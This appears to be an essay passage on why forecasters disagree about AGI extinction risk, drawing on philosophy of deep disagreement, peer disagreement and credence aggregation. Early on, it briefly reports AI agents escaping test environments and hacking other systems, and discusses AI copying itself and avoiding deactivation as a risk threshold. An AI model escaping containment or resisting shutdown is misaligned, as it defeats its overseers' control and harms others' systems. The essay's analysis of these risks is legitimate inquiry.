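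These are not the same people as in 2023, and not all the experts on the panel are concerned about catastrophe. Still, the two groups moved closer in nine months without an organised debate, probably because both were watching AI improve. But they moved closer on AI's importance, which is different from its danger. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts. The sceptics' favourite crux was whether superforecasters would come to see a 5% risk of extinction, and a higher rating for AI's impact doesn't settle that.

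Another 2023 question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The concerned gave this a median chance of 10% and the sceptics 20%. AI has since solved famous open problems, so both sides' forecasts were too low. But neither side had expected a "yes" to change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much.

The shared crux about dangerous abilities remains unresolved. It requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. In 2026 developers disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. Sceptics had asked for real demonstrations instead of theory, and these incidents come much closer to that than anything they had seen in 2023. But an agent that escapes has not shown that it can avoid deactivation if its developers can easily switch it off.

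How hard the test is also depends on how people interpret it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI would only need to run several copies that restart one another or would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which the commenter thought would take a team of human engineers.

Suppose the incidents persuade a typical sceptic that a "yes" is now 50% likely. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 1% after a "yes" and 0.1% after a "no", so this person's estimate should rise to about 0.55%, more than five times the original figure but still far below 20%. Some would resist even this increase. One sceptic had said in advance that an AI might only barely have the three abilities and that a "yes" would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some of the concerned had also said a "yes" would reassure them slightly, because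 it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

### An audience that did move

People with less settled views may respond more to argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the Harvard audience mentioned above changed its mind over about an hour in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case that AI poses an extinction risk. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

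Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, six lowered it, and 54 kept it in the same range. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Newcomers had more to learn from an hour of argument than people who had already taken the same points into account. This may also be why 80 hours changed the superforecasters' estimates so little after a tournament on the subject.

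The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The Harvard audience was self-selected, and the survey asked them to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody checked whether their new estimates lasted.

The event also didn't bring the audience's estimates closer together. Newcomers and experts had given similar estimates beforehand, but afterwards people who had known less about the subject tended to give higher ones.

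## Is this a disagreement that argument cannot resolve?

Weeks of organised argument barely changed what sceptical and concerned forecasters believed, so argument may not be able to resolve this dispute. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin argues that some disagreements cannot be resolved by argument, though philosophers still disagree about whether he is right.

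It starts with two people arguing about errands. One is taking a particular road because he wants to pick up the fish last. The other would rather go to the supermarket last so the ice cream doesn't melt. He says the traffic that way is terrible at this hour, and she points out that it's Saturday. The exchange works because both know the roads and prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream, so neither has to explain these things.

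People also share ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, and a fan who asked why anyone should trust the record book would seem bizarre. Fogelin calls disputes like the one over triples "normal". He thinks even criticism depends on this shared background. To call someone pig-headed is to say that they are ignoring reasons whose force they would recognise if they had less at stake.

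His argument can be written like this:

1. Argument can resolve a disagreement only if the parties share a broad background of beliefs, preferences and procedures.
2. In a deep disagreement the parties lack this background, because their framework propositions clash.
3. Therefore, argument cannot resolve a deep disagreement.

Framework propositions are commitments that people normally argue from rather than about, such as the reliability of the record book. Fogelin also makes the stronger claim that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement, though he doesn't think such disagreements are common. A dispute can be heated, or go on indefinitely because someone is stubborn, without being deep. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be consistent and unprejudiced, agree on the facts, and still disagree after answering every ordinary criticism.

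One of Fogelin's examples is the American dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents call quotas unfair because they benefit some people who have never suffered from prejudice and disadvantage others who have never gained from it. Supporters can accept those facts and reply that the white majority wronged the black minority as a group, so the minority has a claim against the majority. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. More history or statistics wouldn't settle which assumption is right, and Fogelin admits he doesn't see what would.

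The idea comes from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's last manuscript. Wittgenstein compared some propositions to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn, because people can question one thing only while they take others for granted. He imagined meeting people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. We could give them reasons to trust physics, but they might not regard these as reasons. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion," he wrote, and gave the example of missionaries converting natives.

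Sceptics about AGI risk ask to bring background assumptions into the open and discuss them directly. Fogelin considered this remedy and doubted that it would help, because he expected a claim such as "the fetus is a person" to rest on a whole system of beliefs, models and habits of thought that support one another. He also warned anyone who asks for numbered premises that a critic who accepts only valid arguments from premises without exceptions will have to reject nearly all the everyday arguments that seem perfectly good.

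### Can people build common ground as they argue?

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that shared beliefs are often the result of an argument rather than its starting point. In a long debate, people discover weaknesses in their own views and strengths in their opponents', and revise both. In 1986, Lugg saw no way to settle the dispute over quotas, but he thought people might settle it later, perhaps with an argument that doesn't depend on whether groups have moral claims.

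*What are Deep Disagreements?* (Arroyo, 2024) makes the same point using a famous argument of this type about abortion. In 1971 Judith Jarvis Thomson defended abortion without relying on the premise that a fetus is not a person. So people might be able to settle whether abortion is wrong even if they can never settle whether a fetus is a person.

Turner and Wright, in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, think that much of what Lugg describes is not argument. In their view, giving reasons works when the listener can supply whatever a sentence or two leaves out. For example, students who find their professor's office empty but see a steaming cup of coffee on her desk conclude that she will be back soon. They take for granted that coffee cools, that cups of coffee don't appear by themselves, that people rarely vanish between a classroom and an office, and so on without limit. Another premise would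 not be enough for someone who knew none of this, because they would need an education.

Most of us are in that person's position when we face experts' arguments. Biologists argue from the chemistry of RNA, rates of mutation and the fossil record that everything alive today has a common ancestor that lived two or three billion years ago. No extra sentence would enable an ordinary educated person to judge this argument without first studying the subject, but studying is a rational way to change one's mind. Fogelin's stronger conclusion therefore needs another premise, that argument is the only rational way to resolve a disagreement, and Turner and Wright give good reasons to think this premise is false.

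The distinction gives Yudkowsky some support. He suspected that people would need to work through dozens of cases to understand minds as he does. If that is true, he can't be expected to convince a sceptic with a short list of premises, and failing to do so doesn't make his view irrational. However, Turner and Wright also point out that in the hardest disputes people disagree about who counts as competent. A biology student can find out what the course is and who has passed it, but there is no agreed course on the nature of advanced AI. Critics such as Thorstad and Gallow have studied the arguments closely without being convinced.

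### Is suspending judgement a resolution?

Feldman argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* that every disagreement has a rational resolution, even if the people involved are too stubborn to accept it. Suppose two friends disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955. One finds his answer in a trusted encyclopedia, and the other finds hers in an equally good one. Until they have a reason to prefer one encyclopedia, both should suspend judgement. If they do, they have resolved their disagreement, because they no longer believe different things, even though they still don't know who won.

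Feldman thinks framework propositions are no different from other propositions. For example, the evidence either supports the proposition that groups have moral claims, counts against it or is neutral, and if it is neutral, both sides should suspend judgement. If the two sides disagree about what the evidence supports, he says they can discuss this too, and should suspend judgement about it if they find no reason to prefer either view.

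Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, finds suspending judgement a much less plausible response when a scientist and a creationist disagree about the age of the Earth, since it would be odd if both had to do so. But Feldman recommends it only when the evidence is neutral. Here he could say that the evidence favours the scientist and that the creationist should change his mind.

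Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, has a better objection, that Feldman's standard for resolution is too low. Two people could meet it by suspending judgement as soon as they learned that they disagreed, before either had offered an argument. They would then agree only that groups either have moral claims or don't. Henderson calls an argument productive if it gives the parties more relevant common ground than they had before. She thinks Fogelin was asking whether argument can do that in a deep disagreement, and Feldman hasn't shown that it can.

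Her objection is especially strong for AGI risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic ended with a 0.12% probability of catastrophe and the median concerned participant with 20%. Feldman says that people who have degrees of belief can resolve a disagreement by adopting the same degree, but that leaves open which degree to adopt. The average of the two figures is about 10%. Raising the lower figure and lowering the higher one by the same factor, about 13, gives 1.5%. The two sides could agree on either number without learning anything about AI.

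Henderson also points out that Fogelin's claim can be read more modestly. Fogelin wrote that argument becomes impossible "to the extent that" the context becomes less normal, which suggests a matter of degree. On this reading, arguing productively gets harder as people have less common ground, and at some point it becomes impossible in practice, though perhaps not in principle.

### How would anyone know that a dispute is deep?

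David Adams, a philosopher who also advises a hospital on ethics, asks how the parties could ever find out. Adams, in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, discusses Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought over whether to remove her feeding tube. They disagreed about at least three things:

- *What would she have wanted?* Both sides thought that her wishes mattered and seemed to agree on what would be evidence of them, but she had left no written instructions. Adams compares this to the question of who killed President Kennedy. It may never have an answer that everyone accepts, but only because the facts are missing, so it isn't deep.
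- *Was she conscious at all?* People disagreed about this and also about how to find out. This looks deeper, although neuroscientists might one day develop a test that everyone accepts.
- *Is it always wrong to remove a feeding tube from a patient who will die without it?* The two sides started from opposite moral convictions, so this is the best candidate for a deep disagreement. Yet they might still agree that the patient's best interests should decide the matter, and make progress from there.

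Adams concludes that people can discover that a dispute is deep only by trying every argument that might resolve it, so they have to keep arguing as if it were not deep.

Hitchcock (2020), in *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, wants to abandon the concept of deep disagreement. He was in the audience when Fogelin presented his paper in 1983, and at the time he thought abortion was wrong. Fogelin attributed that view to a belief in immortal souls, which Hitchcock considered a caricature. Hitchcock knew the same biology as everyone else in the room and was strongly committed to human rights, yet he felt treated as someone others could convert but not reason with.

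Hitchcock doesn't count a disagreement as deep if the parties could get the evidence they need by methods they both accept. For instance, diners who calculate different shares of a restaurant bill can redo the sum. Even Wittgenstein's believers in the oracle might agree to put a thermometer in boiling water, after asking the oracle for permission if necessary.

He also argues that nobody is justified in deciding that a disagreement is deep, because nobody can be sure they have exhausted the arguments. He demands too much certainty, since someone who has searched the house for a week can reasonably conclude that the keys aren't there. But he describes a real danger. A sceptic who dismisses worry about AI as a substitute for religion, or a concerned person who dismisses scepticism as denial, has an excuse to stop answering the other side's reasons.

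### Two definitions and two answers

According to Arroyo, people answer this question differently partly because they define deep disagreement differently, and Fogelin mixed two of the definitions. In the "logical" model, a deep disagreement is about an ultimate belief, one that nobody can give a sound reason for or against. Such disagreements are rationally irresolvable by definition, so the only question is whether any exist. People do offer arguments about the supposed examples. Berkeley, for instance, argued that physical objects are really mental, so anyone who considers the existence of physical objects an ultimate belief has to show that his arguments, and everyone else's, only seem to be reasons.

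In the "dialectical" model, a deep disagreement is a clash between systems of belief. People can support any of their beliefs with reasons, but those reasons aren't acceptable within the other system. These disagreements vary in depth. Some may be resolvable, and people can make progress on one part while still disagreeing about the rest.

It can be hard to tell whether two people have different systems. Richard Rorty thought that Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine did, because Bellarmine set Scripture against the evidence for Copernicus's astronomy. Paul Boghossian replied that Bellarmine may have had the same standards of evidence as everyone else, together with a surprising theory that one book was the word of God. If so, he and Galileo disagreed about how reliable one source was, which is a more ordinary kind of question.

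Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement". Fogelin coined it, so it has no everyday meaning for philosophers to discover, and they might as well ask directly whether a given dispute can be resolved rationally. This is good advice for disputes about AGI risk, where the label matters much less than what the two sides could still do to resolve them.

### What the two sides on AGI risk share

Concerned and sceptical people share a great deal. They express their beliefs as probabilities, follow the same rules for combining them, and accept the same ordinary evidence, such as benchmark results and laboratory tests. Nearly all of them think human extinction would be terrible, although a few optimists in the podcast interviews would be content for machines to carry on without us. In the adversarial collaboration, each side could list the other's main arguments.

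The best candidate for a deep disagreement is about what counts as good evidence concerning events that have never happened. It came up in the collaboration, where the two sides differed in how far they trusted long theoretical arguments. Their principles might be stated like this:

- *Sceptical:* Trust a theory about something unprecedented only as far as similar theories have turned out to be right.
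- *Concerned:* If a new thing differs from earlier ones in ways that matter, trust the best explanation of how it works more than the record.

The philosopher Michael Lynch has proposed four conditions for a deep disagreement, which Melchior quotes. They are a useful test for these two principles.

| Lynch's condition | Does the dispute meet it? |
|---|---|
| The parties have a common goal in seeking knowledge. | Yes. Both want to know how likely a catastrophe is. |
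| Their principles favour different methods, which can lead to incompatible beliefs. | Yes. One method might lead to a probability of 1% and the other to 50%. |
| They share no further principle that would settle the matter. | Doubtful. Both care whether a method produces accurate forecasts. |
| Each can defend its principle only by a circular argument. | Partly. Each side tends to defend its method by using it. |

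### The case for calling it deep

Both sides can easily end up arguing in a circle, defending a method by using it. A sceptic who is asked why the record is a good guide will naturally answer that relying on it has worked in the past, while a concerned person who is asked why AGI is different will offer a theoretical argument about what intelligence can do. Neither answer will persuade someone who doubts the method behind it.

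The principle they share may also favour the sceptic, who already wanted to judge methods by their record of forecasts. When Ngo asked for successful advance predictions, Yudkowsky questioned whether this was the right test for his kind of theory.

The record of failed predictions has a further problem when the predictions are about extinction. Suppose people have predicted the end of humanity 100 times and have always been wrong. A sceptic might give the next prediction a 1% chance of being right. A concerned person can reply that nobody would be left to count a correct prediction, so survivors would find 100 failures whether the earlier dangers had been small or large.

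The two sides can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it is evidence. A sceptic may count each year without an AI catastrophe as a small reason for confidence, but a concerned person who expects no catastrophe until AI passes some threshold will learn nothing from the years before that point.

### The case against

Both sides use both principles. The concerned appeal to a record when they point out that humans wiped out the mammoths. Sceptics appeal to a theory when they argue that robots will improve more slowly than software, or that too many things would have to go wrong at once. The two sides seem to disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves in this case. That disagreement is closer to Boghossian's version of Bellarmine than to Rorty's.

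The two sides could also study forecasts that don't involve AI. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it would not. They had no record of atomic explosions to consult, yet few sceptics today would say that they should have ignored the calculations. But the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and this didn't happen. With enough examples, the two sides could look for what the successful forecasts had in common. They might have had fewer steps, or relied on theories that people had already tested in similar conditions. Most of these forecasts would be about something less than extinction, so people would have survived to record the successes as well as the failures.

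A study like this might not persuade everyone, because people could disagree about which cases resemble AGI. But they could give reasons for their choices, so Feldman is right at least that people can discuss what supports what.

These principles are also unlike Wittgenstein's hinges. One of his examples was the belief that he had two hands, and he said he wasn't prepared to let anything count as disproof of it. A sceptic who distrusts long arguments can easily imagine being wrong, and could say how often such arguments would have to succeed before she trusted them more.

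The dispute about AGI risk is therefore somewhat deep in Arroyo's dialectical sense, though not in his logical sense, because the two sides weigh evidence so differently that each side's best reasons seem weak to the other. Like the question of who killed Kennedy, much of the dispute depends on missing facts, but here those facts are in the future. The part about unprecedented events is more like the question of whether Schiavo was conscious, since people haven't yet agreed on a test but might still develop one.

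### Unresolved is not unresolvable

The failure to agree so far is weak evidence that agreement is impossible, because a dispute is unresolvable only if no future argument or discovery could settle it. Patterson (2014), in *The Methodological Usefulness of Deep Disagreement*, gives the example of people who argued about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They could have reasoned well from the best theories they had and still failed to agree, because nobody yet knew the relevant facts.

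Some of the missing facts about AI are already becoming available, and experts and superforecasters now agree more closely on its likely impact. But even knowing what eventually happens might not show who had reasoned better. Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe. The median sceptic in the collaboration gave this outcome a probability of 99.88%, and the median concerned participant gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptic's forecast by a factor of only about 1.25. If the concerned participant had instead been 99% sure of catastrophe, the factor would be about 100.

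A catastrophe would favour the concerned participant's forecast over the sceptic's by a factor of about 167, but by then it would be too late to act on the result.

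## How do philosophers handle disputes that argument does not end?

Philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years, and careful people still disagree. Philosophers have therefore had a lot of practice working with opponents they can't convince.

Nine years before he asked for the premises behind AGI ruin, Chalmers argued in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have about theirs. For example, David Hilbert listed 23 open problems in mathematics in 1900, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not universally agreed on an answer to any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence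 on the big questions.

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) compares surveys of professional philosophers from 2009 and 2020. The table shows the share of philosophers at similar groups of departments who accepted or leaned toward the most popular view on three central questions.

| Question | Most popular view | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the mind? | Physicalism: it is entirely physical. | 56.5% | 57.4% |
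| Do we have free will? | Compatibilism: we can be free even if earlier causes determine what we do. | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism: some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. | 56.4% | 59.9% |

These are some of the more popular answers. In 2009, the leading view had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions. Only one view had more than 80% support, roughly that there is a real world outside our minds and that we can know about it.

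Bourget and Chalmers report that among people who answered both surveys, most net shifts in opinion were under two percentage points. Opinion as a whole therefore hardly moved in eleven years. They take this as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, but individual changes can cancel out. If ten people gave up physicalism and ten others adopted it, the net shift would be zero.

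Chalmers explains the lack of agreement partly by what he calls premise deniability. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that hardly anyone will deny, whereas philosophers' arguments for strong conclusions nearly always include a premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. An opponent can also reason backwards from the conclusion: Bensinger's argument for AGI ruin is valid, so anyone who is sure its conclusion is false can infer that at least one of his premises is false. Whether they should do this depends on how good their reasons are for being sure.

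### What argument achieves without agreement

According to Chalmers, argument in philosophy usually leads to "sophisticated disagreement", in which people give up the weakest versions of their views and find out what else they must believe to keep the rest.

One of his examples is utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. A simple version implies that a surgeon should kill a healthy patient if the organs would save five others. Most philosophers think this refutes the simple version. But utilitarians can reply that people do more good in the long run by following rules such as "don't kill your patients", which lets them keep the general theory in a more complicated form.

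The arguments above about instrumental convergence and about chances to intervene had a similar effect. Each side learned what else it has to argue, though the arguments didn't settle the dispute.

Philosophers agree most easily that a specific claim is false. Many once thought that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone is right by luck. For example, a person who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment it shows the correct time has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know the time. Chalmers treats the rejection of the old definition as one of philosophy's clearest successes. Even so, about 24% of respondents to a 2020 survey question on the definition still accepted or leaned toward it.

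Argument also persuades people who haven't made up their minds. Chalmers finds that his arguments win over only a few people on questions where most already have firm views, and more people on questions where most don't. The Harvard audience described above followed the same pattern.

The philosopher Burton Dreben once told Chalmers that "Great philosophers don't argue". Chalmers took him to mean that arguments are easy to rebut, so a philosopher should just develop a thesis and let readers engage with that. Yudkowsky's hope that people would absorb his general picture of minds partly resembles this advice. But the advice suits metaphysics better than forecasting, because accepting a theory of properties doesn't require drastic action such as shutting down an industry.

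### Comparing costs

The philosopher David Lewis thought that people almost never refute a philosophical theory conclusively. According to Pigden and Entwisle's *Spread Worlds, Plenitude and Modal Realism*, he held that critics can usually show only that a theory has greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than it seemed to have. Everyone then has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

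Lewis applied this method to his own most notorious theory, which is about claims that things could have gone differently, such as "you could have missed the bus this morning." He held that such claims are about other worlds, which are as real as ours but completely cut off from it. According to Lewis, you could have missed the bus because somebody very much like you did miss it in one of those worlds.

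Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, explains why Lewis believed that possible worlds are real places. Mathematicians accept sets because sets let them interpret all their theories, and Lewis thought possible worlds were useful to philosophers in the same way. He took this usefulness as a reason to think that they exist. But he admitted that the theory severely contradicts common sense, and he counted this as a serious drawback. He also had to show that no theory with fewer drawbacks, such as one that treats possible worlds as abstract descriptions, could provide the same benefits.

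Lewis decided that the benefits of his theory outweighed its drawbacks, but few of his colleagues agree. In the 2020 survey, about 5% of respondents favoured concrete possible worlds like his, 55% favoured abstract ones, and 30% thought that there are no possible worlds at all. Most of these people could probably agree on what the drawbacks of Lewis's theory are, but they disagree about how much each one matters. Nolan points out in *Lewis's Philosophical Method* that Lewis never gave a full list of benefits and drawbacks or said how to weigh them.

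The two sides in the AGI dispute could draw up similar lists of what their views require them to accept. A typical sceptic in the eight-week collaboration expected AI to surpass human thinking in nearly every field by 2100, so she must accept that people will almost certainly avoid disaster while living alongside such machines. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance must accept that a theory with few successful predictions can justify great alarm about something that has never happened. Each may find the other's consequence much too hard to accept, but both can agree that it counts against the view. New evidence about AI can also change how strongly these consequences count, an advantage Lewis's critics lack because nobody will ever observe another possible world.

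Lewis sometimes treated a poor record as a reason for doubt, as sceptics about AGI do. Nolan quotes him mocking philosophers who would reject ordinary mathematics on philosophical grounds. Lewis asked whether they would boast of philosophy's other "great discoveries", such as that motion is impossible. Yet he asked people to believe in countless unseen worlds because of a philosophical argument. He evidently thought a bad record should make us cautious about such arguments but not lead us to ignore them all.

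### Adjusting principles and cases

Another method, reflective equilibrium, starts from people's judgements about particular cases. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls later applied it to ethics and named it. You look for principles that explain your judgements. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and you continue until they fit together.

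Suppose you believe that you should always save as many lives as possible. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you could turn it onto a side track where it would kill one. Your principle implies that you should turn it, which seems right. In another case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge in front of it. Your principle implies that you should push him, but this seems wrong. You could decide that pushing him is right after all, or change the principle to forbid using a person's death as a means of saving others. If you change the principle, you have to test the new one on further cases.

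Many philosophers face this conflict. In a 2020 survey, 63% said they would turn the trolley, but only 22% would push the man. Their answers also depended on the order in which they considered the cases, which is a weakness of the method. Among those who wouldn't push the man and who gave a definite answer to both questions, 84% would turn the trolley if they had considered that case first, but only 67% would if they had considered the bridge case first. So two people who start with the same principle could end up with different ones because they considered the cases in a different order.

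Reflective equilibrium could still help with the sceptics' principle of judging a theory by how often similar ones have been right. A sceptic who holds this principle may also think physicists were right to trust their calculations before the first atomic bomb test. To reconcile the two, she could allow an exception for theories whose parts people have already tested separately. The concerned would then have a specific goal, which is to show that parts of their own theory have passed such tests.

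### Can rational people agree to disagree?

*Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (Coliva, 2024) treats the failure to converge and disagreement between equals as separate problems. Even if nobody can end a dispute, each person still has to decide how confident to be.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. It applies to two people who started with the same credences and have each updated correctly on what they learned. If their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both credences, both know that the other knows them, both know that the other knows this, and so on.

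Suppose somebody rolls a fair die out of sight, and Ann and Ben want to know whether it shows either a 3 or a 4. Ann learns whether the number is above 3, and Ben learns whether it is above 4. Each knows what the other asked but not what answer the other got. The die shows a 2.

1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so her credence is 1/3. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so his is 1/2.
2. They tell each other these figures. Ann can now work out what Ben knows, but it adds nothing to what she knows, so she says 1/3 again.
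3. Ben reasons that if the number were above 3, Ann would now know that it was a 4 and would have said 100%. It must therefore be 3 or lower, and he changes his credence to 1/3.

Ann changed Ben's credence just by repeating her own, without ever telling him her evidence. This is encouraging for anyone who has good grounds for a belief but can't put them into words.

But the theorem depends on conditions that the two sides in the AGI dispute don't meet. They seem to have started from different credences. Suppose one person starts with a 1% credence in catastrophe and another with 50%, and both then learn something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. Their credences rise to 9% and 91%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but they still disagree. Nolan makes a similar point about Lewis's theory of belief, which allows rational people to start with different credences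 and so doesn't guarantee that they will end up agreeing.

Ben also had to be sure that Ann reasons correctly. If he had thought she might be bad at arithmetic, he would have learned much less from her second answer. A concerned person who hears a sceptic repeat "0.12%" after eight weeks may conclude that the sceptic either has good evidence or still hasn't understood the argument.

### Should you move toward someone you can't convince?

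Philosophers who hold a conciliatory view think you should usually become less confident when someone as well informed and as capable as you disagrees. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they are normally equally good at this, neither should remain confident before they check. Christensen thinks you should judge how reliable your friend is without relying on the calculation in dispute. Otherwise you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you by saying they had just got the answer wrong.

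Adam Elga has a similar view. He says that before hearing your friend's answer, you should consider which of you would be more likely to be right if you disagreed. If you think neither would be, you should give both opinions equal weight. If you always favoured your own answer instead, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you were the better judge without having checked a single answer.

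Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view in 2005, arguing that what you should believe depends on what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and you correctly give 20% while your friend carelessly gives 80%. If you both move to 50%, your friend's mistake counts for as much as your good reasoning. Kelly later gave disagreement more weight, as one part of the total evidence, but he still denied that people should always split the difference.

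Kelly is right that sincerely believing a mistake doesn't turn it into a good reason. But his view is hard to apply, because the person who made the mistake is usually just as sure of having read the evidence correctly. His view is most useful when you can find the mistake. If your friend says that your share of a $90 bill is $450, you don't need to change your own answer at all.

It is less clear who counts as an equal on AGI risk. The superforecasters had excellent records on short-term questions, while the concerned participants had mostly spent longer studying AI. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions, so each may already have reason to think the other a poor judge of the subject. The same could be true of AGI risk, since the two sides disagree about much more than the final probability.

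Deferring to specialists doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers (leaving out people who gave neither answer). The specialists may know better arguments, but believers are probably also more inclined to choose the subject. Both explanations could also apply to AI safety researchers' views on AGI risk.

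Peter van Inwagen's version of the problem is about his own disagreement with Lewis, who thought that free will is compatible with determinism. Van Inwagen thinks it is not. Lewis knew all of van Inwagen's arguments and understood them perfectly. Van Inwagen couldn't believe that Lewis was irrational or less able than himself, but he couldn't give up his own view either. He wondered whether he had some insight that he couldn't put into words, but Lewis could have said the same about himself.

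Yudkowsky is in a similar position when he says he can't convey his understanding of minds. He may have an insight that others lack, but so may an experienced sceptic. Outsiders can't use either person's feeling of insight to decide whom to believe, and the two have the same difficulty if they regard each other as equals.

Some philosophers draw the more general conclusion that no philosophical view is justified. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* describes their argument, which is that the lack of convergence shows that many philosophers are unreliable, and nobody can tell which ones. Chalmers accepts that a community with serious disagreement doesn't collectively know the answer, but thinks that an individual sometimes can. For example, he would still know that he was conscious if all his colleagues denied it. Forecasts about AGI are different, because nobody can learn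 what will happen in 2100 by introspection.

In the 2020 survey, 70% of respondents thought two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% thought they can't. If the majority is right, van Inwagen and Lewis may both have been rational. But someone who thinks the evidence allows both a 0.12% and a 20% credence in catastrophe should wonder why they hold the one they do, especially if it depends partly on which colleagues they happened to meet.

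### Where is the middle?

Two people who agree to meet halfway still have to decide how to calculate the midpoint. The ordinary average of the collaboration's median forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A credence of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means 1 to 4. The geometric mean of 832 and 4, the square root of their product, is about 58. Odds of 1 to 58 are a credence of about 1.7%, so the two methods give results that differ by a factor of six.

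Each method can be right if a further premise is true. The ordinary average makes sense if you think one of the two figures is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. The geometric mean of the odds makes sense if you think the result shouldn't depend on whether people combine their views before or after learning something new. Suppose both people learn something that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they average their credences first and then update, they get 25%. If they update first and then average, they get 22%. With the geometric mean of the odds, they get 4.9% either way.

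The methods also differ in how much weight they give to very confident people. If the sceptic's credence were a hundred times smaller, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, but the geometric method would give only 0.17%. A concerned person could object that the geometric method lets anyone cancel a warning by claiming to be almost certain, while a sceptic could object that the ordinary average ignores how much evidence it takes to be almost certain. "Split the difference" is therefore another disputed premise, and the two sides may well prefer different versions of it.

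### Agreeing on what to do

People can agree on an action without agreeing on a credence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorised agreement". People who want to protect an endangered species, for example, may care about the animals, the stability of an ecosystem or the medicines scientists might discover there. They can support the same law without deciding whose reason is best. Sunstein thinks judges often work like this, because they have to decide cases together while disagreeing about the foundations of law.

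Someone concerned about AGI risk and a sceptic could agree that developers should test new models for dangerous abilities, even if one wants to prevent a takeover and the other wants to prevent fraud. The agreement may not last if a test becomes expensive or finds something that worries only one of them. They would then have to return to the reasons they had set aside.

Two people with very different credences in a catastrophe can sometimes even support the same precaution for the same reason. Suppose the precaution would reduce the risk by a tenth, and the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. A person with a 20% credence expects the precaution to save 160 million lives on average, while a person with a 0.12% credence expects it to save about a million. Both should support it if it is cheap, but a very harmful precaution might seem worthwhile only to the first. This calculation assumes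 that they agree about how well the precaution works, which they may not.

### A deliberately modest argument

The philosopher Richard Chappell used this approach in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. He had noticed that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, offers four premises and asks critics which they reject:

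1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) sooner or later, and we should give at least a 1% chance to its happening within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if progress is slower, humanity might gradually lose its power.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or loss of power, and a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is enough to count as one.

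He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautions. This is much weaker than the conclusion of the argument for ruin. It doesn't imply that catastrophe is likely, so a sceptic could accept all four premises and remain sceptical. For example, if ASI has a 1% chance of arriving soon and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it, the near-term risk is only 0.1%.

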